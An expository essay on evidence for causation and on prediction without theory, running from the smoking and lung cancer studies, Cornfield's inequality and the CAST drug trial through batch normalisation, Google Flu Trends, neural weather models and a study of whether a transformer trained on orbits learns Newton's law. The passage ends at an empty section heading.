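Doctors in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill looked for a reason in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have a disease with that of similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one they also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

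| | Lung cancer patients | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who were non-smokers | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who were non-smokers | 19 of 60 (32%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Male smokers who smoked 25 or more a day | 168 of 647 (26%) | 84 of 622 (14%) |

The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, so they might have pressed them harder about smoking. But some of these patients turned out not to have lung cancer, and they had smoked about as much as the comparison group.

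Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, counts five case-control studies from 1950 that linked cigarettes with lung cancer. All five relied on sick people's memories, so researchers turned to cohort studies, in which they asked people about their smoking first and then recorded who died. The American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. According to *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an early review of the evidence, lung cancer killed 127.2 per 100,000 each year among men who had smoked cigarettes and 12.8 per 100,000 among men who never had.

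Doll and Hill tracked lung cancer deaths among British doctors. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, gives the yearly death rates from the disease as 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Doctors who quit smoking lowered their risk, especially after ten years.

### Fisher's genetic explanation

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done more than anyone to establish randomised experiments, accepted that the figures linking smoking to lung cancer justified more research, but he objected to warning the public (*Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, 1959). He offered two other explanations for the link. An early stage of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

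Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In a group of German twins, smoking habits differed clearly in 12 of 51 identical pairs and in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher then obtained figures on identical twins separated at or soon after birth. Only 4 of those 27 pairs had different habits, compared with 5 of 26 pairs who grew up together.

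He also denied that the figures for heavy smokers and ex-smokers strengthened the case that smoking causes cancer. If a gene explains why smokers get more cancer, he argued, it can also explain why the heaviest smokers get the most. In the early data, cigarette smokers with lung cancer were less likely to inhale than those without it. If correlation proved causation, he wrote, people should believe that inhaling protects them.

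Larger studies later found more lung cancer among people who inhaled. Fisher's twin data showed that genes affect smoking, but he had no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer. He could show without such evidence that the correlation had more than one possible explanation, but the question was how likely his was, and he gave no figures for that.

### Cornfield's inequality

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), worked out how strong Fisher's gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene accounts for all of the smokers' extra risk. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for people with the gene and *b* the risk for everyone else. Let *s* be the proportion of smokers who have the gene, and *n* the proportion of non-smokers who have it. Then:

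- Smokers' risk = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × *s*
- Non-smokers' risk = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × *n*

If people without the gene never get lung cancer, *b* is zero, and dividing the first line by the second leaves *s*/*n*. If they sometimes do, *b* adds the same amount to both lines, which brings the ratio closer to 1, just as adding 1 to both parts of 9/1 gives 10/2. So

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk ≤ *s* ÷ *n*.

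If smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. At most 11% of non-smokers can then have the gene, because otherwise more than 100% of smokers would need to have it.

The gene must also multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. Meeting both minimums exactly would not be enough. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives a sharper limit, which Ding and VanderWeele proved in 2016. If the gene is *g* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by *h*, it can produce a ratio of at most *gh*/(*g* + *h* − 1). A gene ten times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk by at least 81 to produce a ratio of nine.

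The requirement is even harder to meet for heavy smokers. In a commentary on the 1959 paper, Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and colleagues put heavy smokers' risk of lung cancer at about 60 times that of non-smokers. A gene that explained this difference could occur in at most one in 60 non-smokers.

In *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, Schield (1999) contrasts the required ninefold difference with Fisher's twin data, in which non-identical pairs differed about twice as often as identical ones. That comparison is unfair to Fisher, because the twin figures measure how alike relatives are, not how common a gene is among smokers. But Fisher had no better figure, and according to Schield he never replied.

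The inequality shows what anyone who proposes such a gene has to find, but it doesn't prove that no such gene exists. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, adds that although more confounders could explain a small relative risk than a large one, a small relative risk is not necessarily the result of confounding.

Twins eventually provided a direct test. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues studied pairs of Nordic twins in which one had smoked and the other had not. Among identical pairs, the smokers developed lung cancer at about five times the rate of their non-smoking twins, although both had the same genes.

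By 1959 researchers also had some evidence of a mechanism, since painting tobacco tar on mice had caused tumours, but they did not yet know how smoke damaged human lung cells. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues showed that a chemical from smoke binds to a tumour-suppressing gene at the places where lung cancers often have mutations. Anyone who waited for that much detail would have doubted the danger for another 37 years.

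### A mechanism that misled doctors

Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would prevent some of the deaths, and many prescribed the drugs.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987 and had recruited 2,309 by March 1989. Patients first took the drugs knowing what they were, and only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the randomised stage. Most of these received encainide, flecainide or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The investigators had therefore selected the patients in whom the supposed mechanism was most likely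 to work.

Their *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Died of arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died of any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

For about every 22 patients who took them, the drugs killed one who would otherwise have lived through those ten months. The investigators stopped giving them in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped giving that drug too because of excess deaths.

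The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but wrong to conclude that this would help patients. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would then have left the damage untreated. That would explain why the drugs failed to help, but not why they killed people. In 1991 the investigators still could not explain the deaths, but doctors rightly stopped prescribing the drugs to such patients.

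### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Williamson holds that a causal claim in medicine normally needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, a view that goes back to a 2007 paper he wrote with the philosopher Federica Russo.

In a set of lecture slides, the philosopher Phyllis Illari (2016) explains how evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism each cover the other's main weakness. A correlation may come from an unknown common cause, as Fisher suggested about smoking, and finding a mechanism makes this less likely. A mechanism may be real, but others may cancel or outweigh it, as probably happened with the heart drugs. Comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't shows the combined effect of all the mechanisms, including those nobody has discovered.

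Russo and Williamson also appealed to history. The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found in 1847 that far fewer women died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands. He thought doctors carried particles from corpses on their hands, but his colleagues did not believe this explanation, and most rejected the finding. Webb (2018), in *Rationalism, Empiricism, and Evidence-Based Medicine*, blames the rejection on his inability to offer a mechanism before the germ theory of disease, overlooking the one he proposed.

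Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, draws the opposite lesson, that the doctors were wrong to wait for a mechanism while their patients died. How scientists have behaved doesn't settle what they should have accepted. Howick also lists treatments that doctors adopted without a known mechanism. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers still did not fully understand how general anaesthesia works.

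Hormone replacement therapy is a more troubling case because it had both kinds of evidence. In observational studies, women who took oestrogen had much less heart disease than women who did not. Researchers also had a mechanism, in which oestrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and reduced clotting. In 2002, a large randomised trial found more heart disease and strokes among the women on hormones. Howick notes that in the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones don't prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Hormones had appeared to roughly halve heart disease, and by Cornfield's inequality, a confounder only twice as common in one group could have produced that result.

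Some researchers later argued that hormones protect women who start them in their fifties and harm older women, who made up much of the trial. Even if they are right, the two kinds of evidence together had not shown which women would benefit.

Williamson replied to Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and that a randomised trial can provide this. Howick objects that the argument is then circular. If a trial shows that a drug works, something in the body must make it work, but saying so adds no evidence. Howick's objection seems right for a large, well-run trial, where Williamson's version requires no evidence beyond the trial itself. The thesis is more persuasive when the only evidence is observational, especially when the effect is small enough for an ordinary confounder to explain.

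What scientists know about mechanisms also helps when a trial gives an absurd result. In July 2000 Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, divided them into two groups at random, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayers. Howick thinks ordinary statistical criticism is enough to dismiss this result, because mortality did not differ significantly, the other differences were tiny, and a researcher who measures several outcomes will often find one that differs by chance.

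Those are good criticisms, but they would apply to many trials whose results doctors accept. People dismiss this one mainly because nothing else they know allows a prayer to affect the past. Suppose someone gives retroactive prayer one chance in a million of working, and the trial's result would be 100 times more likely if it did. After the trial, they should still give it only about one chance in 10,000. Howick allows for this kind of weighing. He thinks reasoning from mechanisms can count as evidence when the steps are well established, and denies only that every causal claim needs it.

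Knowing the mechanism is most useful for deciding where else a result applies. Webb points out that 45% of Americans over 65 have two or more chronic conditions, yet many trials exclude them. Cartwright discusses a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little because the mothers there often did not control the family's food. Someone who asked how the programme worked might have noticed this problem, which a trial in Tamil Nadu could not have revealed.

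### Can people improve something they don't understand?

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, using a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Two things determine the wheel's speed down the track. It spins more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if they are placed so that its centre of mass begins higher up.

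French students took turns in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two arrangements, with the times, to the next student. They earned more if they and their successor did well. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so this rise closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum. The average score on the ten predictions was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

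In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Fifteen received one that covered only how close the weights should be to the axle, and they mostly built balanced wheels. They understood that factor better than students without a theory but understood the centre of mass less well, because they had hardly ever seen an unbalanced wheel roll.

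In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin praised the experiment but objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Derex and colleagues agree that the students' intuitions narrowed the search and sped up progress. They found that the wheels improved without any improvement in the students' understanding, which is compatible with the students having understood something from the start.

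The students also had an advantage that few traditional craftsmen or healers have. After every attempt, they saw an exact time that depended only on the wheel. When a healer changes a remedy, the patient may recover or die for many reasons other than the remedy.

### Do neural networks learn as traditions do?

*The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence* (August 2026), by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, argues that unexplained practices deserve more respect, and that neural networks show why. For example, Jews washed their hands before meals long before anyone knew about germs. Trask writes that a rationalist would have called this superstition, but the people who did it tended to do better.

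In Trask's view, science and tradition both test beliefs, but on different scales. A scientific study tests one narrow claim quickly, while a tradition tests a whole way of life against famine, plague and war over centuries. A narrow test can "overfit", meaning that its conclusion fits the cases examined but fails elsewhere. Early AI researchers tried and failed to build intelligence from logical rules. According to Trask, neural networks succeeded because training works like a tradition, keeping whatever reduces the error and dropping the rest without requiring a proof at any step.

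Trask is right that a practice can have evidence behind it even if nobody can explain it, as the wheel experiment shows on a small scale. But many useless practices have also survived for centuries. According to Webb, the theory of four humours, which led doctors to bleed their patients, lasted from about 400 BC into the 19th century. Two thousand years of survival did not expose the mistake. A. B. Hill (Doll's co-author on the smoking study) and I. D. Hill maintain that impartial comparisons would quickly have exposed the dangers of bloodletting, in a passage Howick places at the front of *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011).

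Bloodletting survived because a tradition's practices succeed or fail together. If a people wash their hands, store grain well and bleed the sick, they may flourish in spite of the bleeding. Their survival can't show which practice mattered, just as the illness of 1,000 diners who all ate the same four dishes can't show which dish made them sick. A tradition can also survive because it serves a purpose other than the one its followers have in mind. Trask mentions studies that found parents less happy than other adults, and replies that societies without children die out. That is true, but it isn't evidence that children make their parents happy. By Trask's own account, researchers who controlled for more factors produced the better evidence on happiness.

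To determine which way to shift each adjustable number in a neural network, the training program calculates how the error would change if that number alone moved slightly. This is much closer to Mill's method of difference than to waiting to see whether a whole society lives or dies.

Trask goes too far in writing that a belief lasts only as long as it helps, because networks keep some useless parts. If changing a number doesn't affect the error, training on the error alone leaves that number as it is. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about nine tenths of the connections in an image classifier and retrained the rest without losing accuracy. Developers often add a rule that steadily shrinks every number unless the training data push it back up.

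Trask's other example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and surprised commentators with its 37th move in one game. AlphaGo had learned from an enormous number of games, and it could not have justified the move in terms of Go theory. But it did more than apply what it had learned, because before each move it also searched through possible continuations and compared where they led.

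Most AI training also isn't "end-to-end" by Trask's test. A language model in pre-training predicts text, which is only part of the world. Developers took the word "overfit" from statistics because networks often do well on their training data and badly on other data.

### Is machine learning alchemy?

Machine-learning researchers have had this argument too. In a speech at the field's main conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said that machine learning had become "alchemy". He was accepting a prize for work with Ben Recht. He conceded that alchemy had worked. Alchemists improved metallurgy, dyes and glass, but they also believed leeches cured disease and lead could become gold. He thought such methods were good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems used in health care.

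Rahimi read out a message from an engineer whose network had failed. Someone on another team had changed how the software rounded numbers, and the error rate had jumped from under 25% to almost 100%. Nobody could explain why such a small change mattered so much. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain the tools everyone used.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers usually build things before anyone has a theory of them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun also thought the demand for theory was dangerous, because it had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years despite evidence that they worked.

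Batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's examples, shows what each of them had right. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it at Google in 2015. A network calculates in layers, each passing numbers to the next, and usually trains on a small batch of examples at a time. Batch normalisation takes one of these numbers, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If three examples give 2, 4 and 6, the results are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then learns how much to scale and shift them. With this change, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

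Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing what they called "internal covariate shift". As the early layers of a network learn, the average and spread of the numbers they pass on keep changing, so the later layers have to keep adjusting.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested the explanation that batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping the later layers' inputs stable. After the normalisation, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every step, which made those inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. If the explanation had been right, the benefit should have disappeared. The noisy network still trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and faster than one with none.

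For three years, engineers had used a technique that worked while believing a false explanation of why it did. LeCun could fairly say that they would have gained nothing by waiting for the correct explanation, because they could test the technique by training a network with and without it. But the experiment that refuted the false explanation required few resources, and it was the kind that Rahimi wanted people to run.

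Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as training adjusts the network, so the program can safely make larger adjustments. This explanation is also incomplete. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that in very deep networks of a simple kind, batch normalisation makes the calculated adjustments extremely large at the start of training. Researchers have since identified several separate effects, none of which explains every case.

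Partial explanations have still been useful. Batch normalisation works badly when a batch contains only one or two examples, which is predictable from the arithmetic because the average of two numbers is a poor guide to the rest. Language models therefore mostly use related methods that normalise each token's numbers separately. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind listed the benefits of batch normalisation, found another way to get each one, and built image classifiers that did as well without it. In 2025 researchers including LeCun replaced normalisation in language models with a simple S-shaped function, which they chose after noticing that the normalising layers already behaved much like one.

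Theory now guides some decisions that used to depend on trial and error. In 2022 Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically how training settings should change as a network gets wider. They tuned the settings on a network with 40 million adjustable numbers and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. But Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks often train successfully with steps so large that the standard theory predicts failure. Developers still settle many design questions by training small networks with and without a change and keeping the change if the score improves.

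## How far can prediction go without a theory of what is predicted?

Engineers used batch normalisation for years without a correct explanation of it. Anderson (2008), then the editor of *Wired*, proposed in *The End of Theory* that scientists should work this way on purpose. He wrote that "correlation is enough" and argued that researchers with enough data can let statistical programs find the patterns and stop looking for models or mechanisms.

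His inspiration was Google, which ranked web pages by the links leading to them and had no theory of why one page was better than another. His best scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA from the oceans in 2003 and discovered thousands of species. Venter knew only that their DNA matched nothing in the databases, not what they looked like or how they lived.

However, unfamiliar DNA is evidence of a new species only because organisms inherit their DNA and different species have different DNA. Without that theory, Venter would have had only an unusual string of letters. *The End of Theory* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, objected more generally that statistical programs have assumptions built into them, and that without these the patterns they find would be mere coincidences. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the same ten measurements,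 so a program that predicts the eleventh has to favour some curves over others.

Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with the claim that people can increasingly succeed without models. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) quotes Norvig's reply that he never said this and disagrees with it.

### Patterns that every large database contains

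Calude and Longo tried to refute Anderson mathematically. They started from a theorem of van der Waerden's, which can be illustrated with a weather diary that records 1 for each wet day and 0 for each dry one. Any nine consecutive days include three evenly spaced days with the same weather. Eight days can avoid this, as in 01100110, but a dry ninth day would make days 1, 5 and 9 all dry, and a wet one would make days 3, 6 and 9 all wet. A long enough diary must contain any chosen number of evenly spaced days with the same weather.

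Ramsey's theorem extends the idea to relations among people or things. Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. These patterns would appear even if someone filled in the database by tossing coins, so they don't help predict anything. Finding a regularity in a huge database is therefore not enough to show that it means something.

But the patterns that these theorems guarantee are tiny compared with the data. In 1947 the mathematician Paul Erdős proved a result implying that a group of a million people need not include 40 who all know one another or 40 who are all strangers. The link between smoking and lung cancer held across many thousands of men, which is too large a pattern for any theorem of this kind to guarantee.

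Calude and Longo make the stronger claim that the overwhelming majority of correlations in large databases are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they count a string of digits as random if no program can shorten it. Very few strings can be shortened by much. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6%. Nearly all possible databases are therefore random.

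That is true of possible databases, but scientists don't pick theirs at random from all the possible ones. A zip program can usually shrink a long English text by more than half, which it couldn't do with a typical string. The proportion of meaningless correlations in a real database depends on where the data came from and how many comparisons someone makes, so we can't work it out by counting possible databases.

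An analyst can also set aside part of the data and check whether a pattern holds there. Patterns that arose by luck usually fail this check. Calude and Longo do not object to such methods, since they think searching databases can enrich science but not replace it. However, the data set aside usually come from the same conditions as the rest, so a pattern can pass the check and still fail when conditions change.

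### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to publish figures from doctors' reports of flu-like illness, while Google could count searches within about a day.

The engineers began with the 50 million most common searches in the United States and made no assumptions about which ones concerned flu. They tested how well each search, by itself, matched the CDC's figures in nine regions, using weeks that they had left out when fitting it. Then they ranked the searches and combined the best ones, and found that the top 45 together gave the best estimates. Their formula was

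logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error,

where I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that are among the 45, and α is a number fitted to the data. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds.

With so many candidates, some searches were bound to match by luck. If all 50 million had gone up and down at random, the best would still have had a correlation of about 0.45 with one region's figures over 128 weeks. But luck can't explain why the finished formula's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's over 42 later weeks that the engineers had kept aside.

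Seasonal overlap was a bigger problem than luck. Searches for high school basketball ranked among the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The engineers left them out, but any search that people make more often in winter will appear to track flu as long as flu comes in winter. The 42 weeks included only an ordinary flu season, so this problem could not show up in them. The engineers also had to fit the formula without CDC figures for the months outside the flu season, because they had none.

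In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu, swine flu, began to spread. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found that the correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's data fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. Almost half of the search volume in Google's formula came from searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness would have suggested.

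In the second wave the correlation recovered to 0.92, but the estimates were far too low. Correlation measures only whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, so estimates that were always half the true figure would score a perfect 1. Google's revised formula had a correlation of 0.95 in the first wave, but this wasn't a prediction, because the engineers had fitted the formula using data from those months.

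The revised formula then erred in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. News reports of a bad flu season may have prompted healthy people to search, but the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier.

Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 it announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. Outsiders could not confirm this, because Google never published the full list of searches in the formula.

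### Simple repairs

Flu Trends would have done much better if it had used the CDC's latest reports as well as searches. Over the period when it was overestimating, its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.23 for a model that combined these with Flu Trends. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) corrected the estimates with data from the previous three weeks, which reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

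An even simpler rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the most recent figure. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that this rule was more accurate than Flu Trends. They concluded that simple rules can protect against overfitting when conditions change quickly. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity made the difference and suggests that adaptability did. The rule uses only the latest report, so it can't go on overestimating for two years.

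Other results support Castle's view. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that constantly updates the relationship between searches and flu. Adding Flu Trends data to past flu levels reduced this model's error by 16% to 53%, so a more complicated model can do better if it keeps adjusting. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) reports that a model that accounted for the seasons and for changes in how people search outperformed the latest version of Flu Trends, despite using lower-quality search data.

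None of these repairs required a theory of how flu spreads. They worked because doctors kept reporting how much flu-like illness there was. The case counts against Anderson's claim that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", since someone had to ask what the searches were measuring, but it doesn't show that prediction requires knowing the mechanism. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues likewise say in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, that the problems of Flu Trends are not inherent to big data. Google closed the service in 2015.

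### Forecasting weather from past weather

Calude and Longo used weather as an example of how prediction from observations alone soon runs into difficulty. In principle, a forecaster could find a past day that closely resembles today and predict that the same weather will follow. But the average wait for a state to recur is the inverse of its probability, and that probability is tiny when a system has many parts. Suppose 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and every second someone moves a randomly chosen ball to the other urn. The average time before all 100 are back in the first urn is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that finding two matching states of the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

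Neural networks can nevertheless forecast the weather from past weather, without needing a past day that matches the present one. Local situations, such as moist wind meeting a mountain range, recur even though the state of the whole atmosphere never does. A network can learn from them how the weather in each place depends on the conditions around it, then apply what it has learned to combinations of conditions that have never occurred before.

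GraphCast, a weather model that Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, represents the earth's surface as a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. At each point it takes in 227 quantities, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for the present and for six hours earlier. It then predicts the same quantities six hours ahead. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions. To forecast ten days ahead, GraphCast runs 40 of these steps, using its earlier predictions as input for the later ones. The researchers also trained it on runs of up to 12 steps, so that it learned to predict more accurately from input that contained its own errors.

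GraphCast learned to forecast from weather data for 1979 to 2017 and was tested on 2018. It was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures, each combining a quantity, a height and a number of days or hours ahead. Computers calculate the ECMWF forecast from the equations for moving air, heat and moisture. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

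Training a model to minimise squared error pushes it towards predicting the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average can't occur. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 20 metres per second for both towns, which is certain to be wrong for both. GenCast (2024), by Ilan Price and colleagues at DeepMind, avoids this by generating many separate forecasts, each with the storm in a definite place. It outperformed ECMWF's ensemble of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

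Weather services now use such networks every day. ECMWF put its own network into operation in February 2025 and in July added a version that makes multiple forecasts. It reported improvements of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a network developed from GraphCast. Both services still run physics-based models alongside the networks.

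These networks have learned from physics as well as from observations. Nobody measures the wind at every height over every part of the ocean, so ECMWF fills the gaps by combining the available measurements with short forecasts from a physics-based model. GraphCast trained on the resulting record, and its forecasts start from an estimate of the present weather that ECMWF makes in a similar way. Anderson could fairly cite GraphCast as a system that predicts without solving any equations of motion, but it still depends on theory.

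### Weather outside the record

Forecasters most need to know how these networks handle storms and heat waves more severe than any in the training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons from the training data of a network called FourCastNet. When they then gave it the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms, it forecast much weaker storms.

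When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, however, the network could forecast strong storms there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from those in other oceans. It could generalize across oceans, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading networks, including GraphCast, on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the training data. ECMWF's physics-based model was consistently more accurate on these events, although the networks usually did better on ordinary weather. When temperatures broke a record, the networks tended to forecast values too close to the old record, and the larger the margin, the larger their errors.

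A physics-based model has an advantage here because its equations for air and heat still apply at temperatures that nobody has recorded. It can still mispredict record-breaking weather because it approximates clouds and other small-scale processes. The comparisons cover particular networks, most from 2023 or earlier, and later ones may do better. But a good average score isn't evidence that they will, because record-breaking weather is rare and hardly affects the average.

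### A network that predicted orbits but not forces

Physicists already know the law behind planetary motion, so it is a good test of whether a network has learned a theory. Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on moons, tides and falling stones. In *What Good is a Theory?*, a reply to Anderson on the blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) used the step from Kepler to Newton as his example of what science would lose by stopping at patterns.

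Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could take the same step. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network of the type used in language models to predict where each planet would be next. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

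The *inductive bias probe* was developed as a test because a network can predict well in more than one way. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. To reveal this tendency, researchers give the network very little new information and see how it generalises.

A simpler experiment from the same paper shows the procedure. A marker starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and each move takes it right, takes it left or leaves it where it is. A network reads lists of moves and learns to predict which one could come next. The probe then works as follows:

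1. Give each square a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin.
2. Train a copy of the network to predict the label from the moves, using only 100 examples.
3. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples and labels.
4. Compare the copies' answers for new lists of moves.

The move lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square. If the network keeps track of the marker's position, each copy should give both lists the same label. Lists that end on different squares should often get different labels. The researchers score the network on both comparisons, because a network that gave every list the same label would score perfectly on the first without learning anything.

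On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the network scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. Yet the move it gave the highest probability was legal every time. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures, so the first network's low scores weren't inevitable.

The researchers found a plausible explanation in the board game Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves played, it often got the pieces wrong but the legal next moves right. It had learned enough about the board to do what its training rewarded, since a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same ones.

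For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' and sun's masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Copies of the network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones. The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predicted forces. For one sample of solar systems it found that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas. When a simpler program received the true states instead of the orbits, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

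The network failed even though the researchers gave it two force measurements from each test orbit. Nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. With the measurements, the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. The researchers got another nonsensical formula when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

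The experiment shows that the network's forces did not follow Newton's law, but not what the network was doing instead. The search program always returns some formula, even for predictions that are mostly error, so a formula with cosines of cosines doesn't mean the network was calculating them.

### Ellipses or forces

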